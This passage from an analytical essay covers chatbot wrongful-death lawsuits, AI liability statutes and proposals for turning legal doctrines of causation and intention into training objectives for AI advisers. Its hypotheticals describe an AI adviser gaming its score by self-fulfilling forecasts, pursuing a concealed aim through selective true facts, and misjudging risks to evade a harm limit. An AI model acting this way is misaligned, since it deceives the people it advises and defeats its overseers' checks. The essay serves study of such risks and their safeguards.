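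The lawsuits over deaths are much harder. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google after her son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in 2024 at age 14. He had spent months talking to chatbots that played fictional characters. The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case before trial. At that stage, a judge must assume that the facts the claimant alleges are true. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida ruled on the request in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025).

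Garcia alleged that the chatbots' human-like manner led her son to read too much meaning into what they wrote, and that this caused his death. The judge found this allegation sufficient for her claim that Google was liable as the maker of a defective component, since Google had allegedly contributed technology to the app and helped integrate it. The defendants argued chiefly that the First Amendment's free speech protection barred the claims and that the app was not a product. They relied less on Setzer's own act. Courthouse News reports that Character Technologies cited earlier lawsuits that blamed suicides on an Ozzy Osbourne song and the game Dungeons & Dragons.

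The judge declined to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed, a distinction close to the one in *Winter*. According to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025), she allowed claims including wrongful death to proceed and dismissed a claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided what had caused the death.

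The dispute over causation is more direct in *Raine v OpenAI*. Adam Raine died by suicide in April 2025, aged 16, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents' *First Amended Complaint* alleges that OpenAI had dropped a rule requiring ChatGPT to refuse to discuss self-harm, and that ChatGPT then encouraged their son instead of ending the conversations. It also alleges that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm without triggering any safety measure.

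In their complaint, the parents allege that both ChatGPT's design and its lack of warnings were a "substantial factor" in their son's death. In California, this means a factor that a reasonable person would consider more than a remote or trivial contribution, so the parents do not have to show that ChatGPT was the only cause. They also allege that their son was using it in a reasonably foreseeable way, and that proper warnings would have enabled them to monitor or prevent his use.

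Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports OpenAI's position that ChatGPT did not cause the death. Its argument is largely about factual cause. OpenAI says that the teenager had described suicidal thoughts going back several years before he used ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

The other argument concerns his own conduct. In its reply to the lawsuit, quoted by Futurism, OpenAI argues that any harm was caused "directly and proximately, in whole or in part" by his misuse of ChatGPT. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine's ChatGPT Rule Violations as Potential Cause* adds that the filing also lists "unforeseeable use". This resembles the intervening-act defence, but it does not require OpenAI to show, as in *Kennedy*, that a fully informed adult made a free choice. The words "in part" also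 leave room for a jury to divide responsibility, which California allows in civil cases.

American courts traditionally treated suicide as breaking the chain of causation in negligence cases, unless the defendant had a duty to prevent it or had caused the person's mental state. California's nearest precedent about human advisers, *Nally v Grace Community Church* (1988), is unfavourable to the families. The state's Supreme Court held that church counsellors who were not therapists had no duty to refer a suicidal man to a professional. Product-defect claims avoid some of this difficulty because they concern how a company built and sold a system, not how a counsellor should behave.

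### Where the cases stand

The Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) grouped 12 cases against OpenAI, including *Raine*, and paused them until a trial judge took over. The pause stopped further argument about whether the claims were legally adequate. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, describe four more private suits filed in San Francisco in October, which the lawyers expect to join the group. On 1 December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* described families still waiting to learn whether the company can be held legally responsible.

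Other cases raise different causal questions:

- Harm to someone else: Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) explains that a state case asks whether ChatGPT contributed to her death, while a federal case asks whether it contributed to his. In April the federal judge refused to pause the second case, without deciding either question. If a court found that Soelberg's delusions had left him unable to answer for his actions, he would fail Moore's condition that an intervening actor be a responsible agent.
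- Following instructions: Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports a suit by the parents of a woman who died after ChatGPT allegedly designed a schedule for reducing her anti-seizure medication. This is closer to *Winter* than *Raine* is, because the alleged fault lies in an answer that a patient trusted.
- Failing to act: Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a man who says that ChatGPT's advice led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. He would have to show that he would otherwise have gone to a doctor in time.
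- A crime by the user: a woman is suing over a shooting at Florida State University that ChatGPT allegedly encouraged. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone.

None of these rulings decides whether a chatbot's answer caused a death. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), a law journal commentary, expects causation to be the central issue in the negligence and wrongful death claims, and the outcomes to depend heavily on the facts of each case.

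State governments have taken an approach that may avoid much of that dispute. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight other states followed in October. Bernard and Hendrix report that the eight states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety. To prove that, a state would need evidence of what OpenAI told the public and what it knew, and would depend less on showing why any one person died.

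### What California's statute rules out

Companies might also try to blame the AI itself. Under section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, passed in 2025, anyone sued for harm allegedly caused by an AI they developed, modified or used cannot defend themselves by claiming that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, after the events in *Raine*.

Under the section, a defendant can still dispute causation and foreseeability, raise other defences, and argue that another person or company was at fault. For example, a developer can argue that the lenders made their own decision to withdraw, but it can't avoid liability by arguing that its AI acted autonomously in announcing 0.

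When an AI only gives answers, the statute leaves the most important defence untouched, which is that a person chose to act on the answer. A person nearly always makes such a choice. The statute matters most when an AI acts directly, for example by moving money without approval, because there may be no human choice between its decision and the harm.

### The European directive

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, so an injured person can claim compensation for a defect without proving that the manufacturer was careless. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it applies to products that companies put on the market after that date.

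The directive also makes it easier to prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and presume that its product was defective if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes either excessively difficult to prove, the court can presume a defect, a causal link or both, provided the claimant shows that they are likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut these presumptions.

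Under another provision, a manufacturer's liability to the victim isn't reduced when a defect and a third person's conduct both cause the damage. The injured person's own fault can still reduce or remove that liability. A manufacturer would therefore gain less by blaming a user who hurt someone else than by blaming a user who hurt himself.

It is less clear whether a wrong answer counts as a defect. The directive's introductory text excludes information, such as the content of e-books and media files, from the definition of a product. The EU's highest court took a similar view in *Krone* (2021), under the previous directive. A newspaper's health column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader who followed the advice suffered a skin reaction, but the court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper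 a defective product.

A company could argue that a chatbot's medical answer is information, like that column. A patient could reply that the defect is in the software, which generates dangerous answers, and that the answer only revealed the defect. The patient's argument seems stronger when the software is meant to answer medical questions, but courts have not yet applied the new directive to such software.

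The firm and its lenders would gain nothing either way, because only individuals can claim compensation under the directive. They can claim for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), and damage to some property and data, but not for purely financial losses. A proposed companion law, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to prove causation in claims based on fault, but the European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

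### Should unforeseeable harm excuse the developer?

Negligence law generally limits liability to foreseeable harm, which is hard to apply to AI systems whose behaviour surprises even their developers. Suppose a chatbot misreads an unusual abbreviation and recommends a dangerous dose to a patient. The patient will describe the harm as an injury from a wrong medical answer, which anyone could foresee, while the developer will describe it as an injury from misreading that abbreviation, which nobody predicted. The result may depend on how broadly the court describes the harm.

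Abungu (2026) argues in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* that courts should favour the broad description, mainly when deciding whether the developer owed a duty of care. Abungu reasons that developers choose to build systems that are hard to understand and predict, often because such systems perform better, and so should not escape liability by pointing to that unpredictability. Courts would still examine the particular facts when deciding whether the developer was careless and whether the harm was too remote.

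The proposal concerns physical injuries caused by AI agents that work with little or no human oversight, so it only partly fits AI advisers. It would help most in a case like the misread abbreviation, and less where the developer's main defence is that the user made a free choice, because courts would consider that defence at the stage where Abungu would keep the existing rules. Abungu also discusses Gabriel Weil, who would relax the foreseeability requirement at that later stage and hold developers liable if they could have anticipated the general risk.

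Rane argues in *The Foreseeability Paradox* that current law gives AI developers a reason not to investigate risks, since a harm that nobody investigated is easier to call unforeseeable. Ordinary users can't predict how an AI will fail, because its mistakes are unlike human ones, but developers could learn much more by testing it. Rane would keep foreseeability as the basis for liability but make responsibility depend on how each party behaved, given what it knew about the system's tendencies. Developers could defend themselves by publishing thorough studies of the system's behaviour and having independent testers check it in realistic use.

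The complaint in *Raine* alleges that OpenAI tested GPT-4o, the model Adam Raine used, mostly on single questions, and that it scored 100% on a test about instructions for self-harm but only 73.5% when OpenAI later tested it on longer conversations. If a jury accepted that account, Rane's approach would focus on why OpenAI had not run the more realistic test before release, rather than on whether anyone had foreseen this particular conversation.

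Rane's approach gives less guidance on the user's share of responsibility. Rane wants courts to ask, among other things, whether a person could override the AI. When the AI only gives advice, a person almost always can, although people often follow the advice. Rane cites a case over a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot and describes the jury as unconvinced by Tesla's argument that the driver should have been paying attention. The jury did reject the claim that the driver's failure excused Tesla, but it put 67% of the fault on the driver and 33% on the company.

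### Treating an AI as though it had intentions

Gervais and Nay argue that courts already treat intention as a practical tool rather than a fact about someone's inner life. A court can convict a corporation, which has no mind, and can enforce a contract against someone who privately meant it as a joke. In the same way, they say, courts could treat an AI's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose and attribute that conduct to the people or companies behind the AI. The AI would not become a legal person or bear any liability itself.

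They propose that courts consider five factors:

- Autonomy: how far the system chooses its own methods.
- Persistence: whether it keeps pursuing a goal when it meets obstacles.
- Reliance: whether its designers built it to win people's trust.
- Opacity: how difficult it is to explain what it did.
- Setting: whether it operates in a high-risk field or deals with vulnerable people.

To support the second factor, they report an experiment in which AI agents faced a series of failures designed to block their task. In 50 trials, no agent abandoned its original goal for another. This is evidence that such systems pursue goals steadily, but it does not show that they intended any particular side effect.

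The factors apply well to a companion chatbot designed to keep people talking. Gervais and Nay argue that if such a chatbot holds users' attention by exploiting their loneliness, the resulting harm is not an accident, because the chatbot is doing what its designers built it to do. A court could reach that conclusion without finding that anyone wanted the user to suffer.

The five factors are much less useful for telling one forecaster from another. The adviser that announces 0 to improve its score and the one that announces 0.4 because it is correct could both run on equally opaque networks, serve the same lenders and invite the same trust. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, only the first intends firms to fail, but the two could rate the same on at least three of the five factors. Opacity is a reason to make a company explain its system, which a court could do by shifting the burden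 of proof, but it is not evidence of intention.

### Liability without intention

A company can be liable for harm its AI did not intend, because negligence depends on the company's conduct and product liability depends on the product. Neither requires anyone to have wanted the harm. Even oblique intention, which requires only foresight that a result is virtually certain, is a much stricter standard than carelessness.

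The firm's case shows how much intention and liability can differ. We assume that the company owes the firm a duty of care and that a careful company would have announced 0.4.

| What the AI announces, and why | Does it intend failures? | Could the firm have a claim? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, because it ignores its own influence | No | Not on these figures, since 0.4 would have hurt the firm more |
| 0.4, because it is correct | No | No, since the company was careful |
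| 0.4, because its training favoured failures | Yes | No, since a careful company would have announced the same figure |
| 0.2, because of a software fault | No | Yes, if carelessness let the fault through |
| 0, because it improves the AI's score | Yes | Yes, if the company was careless in training or testing it |

The software fault lowers the firm's chance of survival to 0.3, although the AI has no aim. The AI whose training favoured failures has a harmful aim, but its answer does no more damage than a careful one would. The company may have been careless to release that AI, but the firm cannot show that this made a difference.

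In the two rows where a claim is possible, the firm would still struggle to prove factual causation, because the figures alone can't show that carelessness probably ruined any particular firm. The firm might therefore lose even against a company that was clearly at fault.

Intention still matters for some claims. Someone who sues for deceit must prove that the defendant knew a statement was false or did not care whether it was true. In California, a jury can award punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating the victim, if the defendant acted with malice, oppression or fraud. The plaintiffs in *Raine* seek them, alleging that OpenAI consciously disregarded the safety of young users. Both depend on the state of mind of the people who ran the company. Proof that an AI had learned to steer its users could help show what those people knew or chose to ignore, but only if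 they had seen signs of it before the harm occurred.

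## Should the legal distinctions be built into an AI adviser's objective?

Courts use the doctrine of the intervening act, and moral philosophers use double effect, to judge what someone has done. Developers could instead turn each doctrine into a rule for training an AI adviser:

- The no-credit rule: give the adviser no credit for effects that run through the user's decision.
- The no-steering rule: the adviser must never choose an answer for its effect on the outcome.

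Both are simplifications for the sake of comparison, but researchers have proposed training methods that come close to each.

### Giving no credit for the user's decision

In the firm's causal graph, two routes lead from the forecast to the adviser's score:

- forecast → score
- forecast → lenders' decision → survival → score

The short route exists because the score compares the forecast with what happened, and the long route exists because the lenders react. The reward for reporting 0 comes from the long route, and the no-credit rule removes the first arrow of that route.

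Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, describe how to train an AI in this way. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify a reward for it and easy to cause harm by deliberately acting on it. A person's political beliefs may be delicate, and so may a share price, since trying to influence it may be illegal.

The designers pick a default action and estimate the state the delicate part would be in after that action. They then score every action as though the delicate part were in that state. In symbols, the AI maximises the expected value of U(a, Z₀) instead of U(a, Zₐ), where U is its utility, a is its action, Zₐ is the state of the delicate part after that action, and Z₀ is its state after the default. This objective is path-specific because it counts only effects that travel along permitted paths.

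For the firm, the delicate part is the lenders' decision. If the default is silence, they renew with probability 0.6, and the expected Brier losses are:

| Forecast announced | Loss if lenders react | Loss if lenders act as they would after silence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The best report is now 0.5. A counterfactual oracle would also report 0.5, with the same drawback that the true chance falls to 0.45 once the lenders read the report. If the default were instead to announce 1, the designers would score every forecast as though the lenders always renewed, and the adviser would report 0.7.

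Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent that has to reach an ice cream. A long path earns a reward of 1, because the ice cream melts on the way. A short path would earn 10, but a person is blocking it. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short path. An agent scored as though the person always stayed on the path has no incentive to push them, so it takes the long path. But if the person falls into the river for some other reason, this agent will take advantage of the harm and use the short path.

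Stuart Armstrong, who co-designed the counterfactual oracle, proposed a similar method in which designers list the routes of influence they want to ban. The AI averages its expected score over the values of a banned variable b, using the probabilities those values would have after the default action:

Σ P(b = β | default) × E[score | b = β, a].

For a forecast of 0, the expected loss is 0.7 if the lenders renew and 0.2 if they withdraw. The average is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.50, as in the table.

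The method assumes that anything that could happen to the banned variable after the default action could also happen after every other action. The firm example breaks this assumption because no lender renews after a forecast of 0, so the adviser can't observe what follows such a renewal. It could use the results of renewals after other forecasts, but only if the forecast affects the firm's survival through the lenders alone. If suppliers also read the forecast, those results could mislead the adviser, and it could still improve its score by frightening the suppliers, because their reaction isn't banned.

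The no-credit rule would exclude too much if it applied to every kind of advice. An AI adviser affects the world only through its advice, so only accuracy would be left to reward. A medical adviser could get no credit for a patient's recovery, because recovery depends on the patient's decision to follow the advice. Designers would have to allow credit for some effects of advice, perhaps for what a treatment does once the patient has chosen it, but not for changing what the patient wants.

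Farquhar and colleagues made this kind of distinction when they tested their method on Krueger and colleagues' simulated news recommender. They let the recommender benefit from winning users' loyalty but not from changing their interests. This slowed the change in users' interests without meaningfully reducing accuracy. It did not stop the change, because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw, so even random recommendations shifted their interests somewhat. The method makes an AI safe only if the delicate part (here, users' interests) is also "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that stability is hard to prove.

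### Why a causal graph does not show where responsibility stops

The no-credit rule resembles the doctrine of the intervening act, under which another person's voluntary act can cancel legal causation even though the first person created the situation. Ashton leaves the doctrine out of the definitions of intention because this cancellation is hard to express in a causal graph. An arrow from the forecast to the lenders' decision means that changing the forecast changes how likely they are to renew, however free and well informed they are.

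*The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) represents the doctrine by deleting the arrow from the defendant's act to the intervening factor, and likens legal causation to a path-specific effect. The resulting graph would be false for the firm's case, since the forecast does affect the lenders. Designers could still use it as an objective by scoring an adviser as though the arrow were missing. The guide also requires the intervening factor to be unforeseeable. Under that requirement, an adviser that reliably predicted its readers' choices could almost never rely on the doctrine.

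A richer model can reproduce the legal judgement. In an example from *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013), Anne negligently spills petrol and Bob throws a cigarette into it. The law treats Anne's act as a cause of the fire if Bob is merely careless, but not if he acts maliciously. The spill, the cigarette and the fire are the same in both versions, so the model needs variables for Anne's and Bob's states of mind and a ranking of how seriously each broke a norm.

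Canada's Supreme Court recently made a similar distinction in *Hemmings v Padmore*, a negligence case. According to *The dustbin of history?* (Plaxton, 2026), the judges unanimously rejected the term "legal causation" in favour of "remoteness". Three of them wrote that only factual causation is a strictly causal question, while remoteness requires a value judgement about whether the defendant should be liable. If they are right, an AI would need to learn the values that courts apply, as well as learning from data about causes and effects, to tell where responsibility stops.

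### Never choosing an answer for its effect

The no-steering rule concerns the adviser's reasons. In Ward and colleagues' terms, the adviser must not intend any outcome on a list its designers draw up. It may still predict how the lenders will react, so it can announce the self-consistent answer, 0.4, whereas the no-credit rule leads to 0.5.

Intention requires a causal path from the answer through the outcome to the adviser's utility, so training can discourage steering by cutting that path at either end. A path-specific objective leaves out the forecast's effect on the lenders. Consequence-invariant training lets the adviser model the lenders' reaction but keeps the results of released answers from affecting its training. Neither method proves that a trained adviser has no aims, because the adviser might acquire a goal that its training never rewarded.

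The rule needs a list of outcomes because a ban on intending any effect at all would rule out ordinary helpfulness. In another of Ward and colleagues' examples, a recommendation algorithm earns a reward of 1 whenever a user watches what it suggests. The user prefers either comedy or drama and will watch anything that matches that preference, but will also watch addictive content of any kind. The algorithm can therefore earn the full reward by recommending what the user prefers or by recommending addictive content. It intends the user to watch in both cases, so a no-steering rule would forbid both if it covered watching and allow both if it didn't.

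Ward and colleagues also describe a hypothetical user who isn't tempted by addictive content. They use this example only to explain what an intervention is, but designers could adapt it into a ban on manipulation by scoring recommendations according to how this user would respond. Matching content would still earn 1, and addictive content would earn 0. But the designers would have to decide which influences count as exploiting a weakness.

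Farquhar et al. and Ward et al. tested their methods on games, recommenders and chatbots. The cases below, on lenders, depositors and flood warnings, extend their ideas to advice.

### Harm through willing people

Suppose a flaw in training has made an adviser prefer that the firm fail. Three lenders consult it, and any one of them could ruin the firm by withdrawing. The firm has lost a customer, and the adviser predicts that each lender would withdraw with probability 0.9 if told. It tells all three. If their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one withdraws is 0.999. Each lender chooses freely and knows the relevant facts.

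A rule copied from *Kennedy* would never count this harm against the adviser. That exemption does limited damage between people, because they can seldom be sure how others will respond to a piece of news. But an adviser that has many users and predicts them well can find some who will freely do almost any act that serves its objective.

The no-credit rule works better as a training objective, because it gives the adviser no reason to look for such lenders. But the rule removes penalties as well as rewards. If designers exclude effects that pass through the lenders' decision from the score, they also exclude any penalty for ruining the firm. Training would then not correct an adviser that acquired its preference by accident.

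Designers could fix this by leaving out the user's decision when they reward the adviser and including it when they estimate harm. A limit on foreseen harm would then count the 0.999 chance of ruin, however many free choices the ruin depended on. Bengio and colleagues' guardrail does this by checking each answer's predicted harm outside training. The no-steering rule also forbids the adviser's conduct, but developers can enforce it only if they can detect the adviser's aim.

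### A concealed aim

Under a rule modelled on *Field*, the adviser's purpose would not matter as long as the user knew what they were doing. When it quashed the conviction, the Court of Appeal (2026) noted there was no evidence that Field had "administered" the alcohol. An AI adviser never administers anything, so such a rule would excuse most of what it could do.

An adviser with a concealed aim can pursue it without lying. Suppose it knows five encouraging facts about a firm and five discouraging ones, and tells a lender only the discouraging ones. The lender's estimate of the probability that the firm would survive if the loan were renewed falls from 0.6 to 0.3, although the adviser's own estimate is 0.7. The no-steering rule forbids this, but checking whether each statement was true wouldn't reveal the breach.

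A ban on deception would help only if it covered misleading selections of facts. The legal claim of deceit does not obviously cover these. Ashton lists four elements: a statement of fact, knowledge that it is false, an intention that the other person act on it, and harm to that person from doing so. The adviser made no false statement. A broader ban could cover any answer that moves the reader further from the adviser's own estimate. The adviser would violate that ban, because the gap between the reader's estimate and its own grew from 0.1 to 0.4.

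Even the broader ban would not cover an adviser that wants the firm to fail but announces 0.4 because that figure is correct. Agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others, deals with hidden aims more directly. *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law* (Boeglin, 2026) explains that an agent owes a duty of loyalty to the person it acts for, and may not advance its own interests or a third party's unless that person expressly agrees. If designers modelled an adviser on this duty, a hidden preference for the firm's failure would be a fault even when the forecast was accurate. *Field* decided only whether a secret aim makes another person's choice uninformed, not whether an adviser may have one.

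### An honest forecast that starts a run

Suppose a bank will fail with probability 0.3 if the adviser gives no forecast. If the adviser announces a probability f of failure, frightened depositors change the true chance to 0.18 + 0.8f.

| Rule the adviser follows | Forecast of failure | Chance of failure afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| It stays silent | none | 0.30 |
| No-credit rule, with silence as the default | 0.30 | 0.42 |
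| No-steering rule, with a self-consistent answer | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Both rules allow a forecast that makes the bank more likely to fail. The no-steering rule does worse here, because the adviser can honestly announce 0.9 without aiming to cause withdrawals. In Farquhar and colleagues' terms, the depositors' confidence is unstable, so removing the incentive to damage it doesn't protect it.

A limit on foreseen harm would help here, but a ban on deception wouldn't, since the forecast of 0.9 is true. Compared with silence, announcing 0.9 raises the log-odds of failure by about 3.0 and announcing 0.3 raises them by about 0.5, so a limit of 1 on the increase would block only the 0.9 forecast. The adviser might also warn the banking regulator privately, which could avoid a bank run and still put the forecast to use.

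### Answers the adviser withholds

Withholding the forecast could harm depositors who would have used it to move their savings in time. Under a no-credit rule with silence as the default, the adviser gains nothing from a warning that saves lives.

A strict no-steering rule has a different problem, because it forbids answers chosen to prevent harm. An adviser that warns residents of a flood in order to save them breaks the rule, since it has chosen its answer for its effect. It could give the same forecast simply because it was accurate if the residents had asked about flooding, but when nobody has asked, preventing harm may be its only reason to speak. Withholding a forecast to avoid a bank run also breaks the rule.

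The fix is to give the adviser a duty to warn. Suppose a resident has a 0.1 chance of dying in the flood without a warning and a 0.01 chance with one. Silence raises the log-odds of death by about 2.4 compared with warning. If the adviser were not allowed to raise the log-odds by more than 1, whether by speaking or by staying silent, it would have to warn the resident. Designers could put this duty in code outside the trained adviser, where other people could inspect it.

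Designers would also have to decide whom the adviser must warn. Criminal law usually avoids imposing a general duty to help strangers. Ashton notes that a failure to act can be murder only if the person who failed to act owed the victim a duty of care. An adviser that had to prevent every harm it could foresee would be pursuing outcomes across the world, and designers restrict AI to answering questions partly to avoid that.

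Withholding a forecast can also reveal information. Suppose an adviser publishes forecasts for 95 banks and withholds them for the five where publication would start a run. Depositors who know the policy can identify those five. If the adviser also withheld forecasts for 45 healthy banks, picked at random, only one in ten of the withheld forecasts would be for a vulnerable bank, but customers would lose 45 harmless forecasts.

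### A fixed limit or a proportionate one?

A fixed limit on harm restricts answers only by how much they raise the risk. Under the proportionality condition of double effect, the benefit must also be large enough to justify the added risk. The honest forecast of 0.4 raises the log-odds of the firm's failure by 0.41, whether its readers are curious or are about to lend a pension fund's savings. A fixed limit would therefore allow the forecast in both cases or in neither, while a proportionality test could allow it for the pension fund and refuse it to the curious.

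A fixed limit can also ignore how serious the harm is. In discussing recklessness, Ashton observes that the same small probability matters far more when the possible harm is a death than a broken window. Under the Model Penal Code, recklessness instead depends on whether the person consciously disregarded a "substantial and unjustifiable risk", considering the purpose of the conduct and what the person knew. Ashton concludes that in many ways programmers would find it harder to prevent recklessness than intended harm. They would need to rank outcomes by severity and adopt an outside standard of acceptable risk, which might change.

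If designers measure risk in log-odds, they might need different limits for different harms. An increase of 1 in log-odds takes a probability of 0.5 to about 0.73, but takes a probability of one in a million only to about 2.7 in a million. Designers might want to rule out an increase that small for a catastrophe, but not for a broken window.

Proportionality becomes less reliable when an AI searches through many answers. Suppose 1,000 possible answers would each do more harm than good, and the adviser wrongly judges 1% of them to be worthwhile. A person who thought of one such answer would probably reject it. An adviser that examined all 1,000 would find about ten that seemed justified. A fixed limit is less vulnerable to these errors because no estimated benefit can override it, although the adviser can still underestimate the harm.

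The two tests can work together, with a fixed ceiling for grave harms and a proportionality test for harms below it. Neither would replace the no-steering rule, because double effect also forbids using harm as a means, and an adviser could stay under the ceiling in every case while steadily choosing answers that hurt the same firm.

### Is law a good model for AI design?

Boeglin argues that AI researchers have mostly treated law as a way to penalise bad conduct, when it could also teach an AI how to act. Lawmakers and judges have spent centuries working out how one person can act for another without abusing the position. An AI can learn their solutions from statutes and court decisions, and these solutions are more specific than appeals to fairness or dignity.

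In Boeglin's example, a user asks ChatGPT to book the best hotel room in a town on the day of a major car race. A duty of loyalty would forbid it from picking a worse room to earn OpenAI a higher commission. Rules about an agent's authority would also help it infer how much the user would want it to spend. Boeglin accepts that an AI can't currently face prosecution or owe such duties, but holds that it can still learn from them.

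Ashton gives a more practical reason to start from law. Definitions of intention based on precedent are more likely to protect programmers from legal action than definitions drawn from psychology or ethics. Ashton also worries that definitions from those fields could influence the law without democratic approval.

Boeglin expects critics to object that law is flawed, incomplete, burdensome and centred on humans. The last objection is especially serious for the doctrine of the intervening act, which courts developed to assign responsibility after a harm, usually between people with similar foresight. As Ashton points out, people can judge what another person ought to have known because they share so much experience, but an AI might have any mixture of knowledge and ignorance.

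Optimisation makes this worse. A court decides one dispute at a time and can leave a word like "informed" vague until a case requires more precision. A training process has to score every answer, and it rewards answers that only just meet the definition. Ashton suggests that an algorithm might even misjudge probabilities to avoid counting as intending a harm. For instance, announcing 0 actually raises the firm's chance of failure from 0.5 to 0.8, which a harm limit of 1 would block. If the adviser estimated the new chance at 0.6, the limit would allow the announcement. If developers rewarded the adviser for giving answers that the limit allows, training could teach it to make that error.

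Law has always had to deal with clever people looking for loopholes, and a defender of legal models can fairly reply that any rule written for AI would face the same pressure. But courts and legislatures usually close a loophole after someone has used it, and an AI adviser could use one with thousands of people before anybody noticed.

The objection is strongest against doctrines that limit blame. When a court holds that a user's free choice broke the chain of causation, it declines to hold someone responsible for a past harm. An AI trained to treat that rule as an exemption could learn to cause harm through willing people, which the court did not recommend. Duties of loyalty, disclosure and care are better models because they set out how an agent should behave before any harm occurs. They also rely on judgement, and they mainly protect the person who receives the advice. An adviser loyal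 to the lenders would still announce 0.4, so its designers would need a separate limit to protect the firm.
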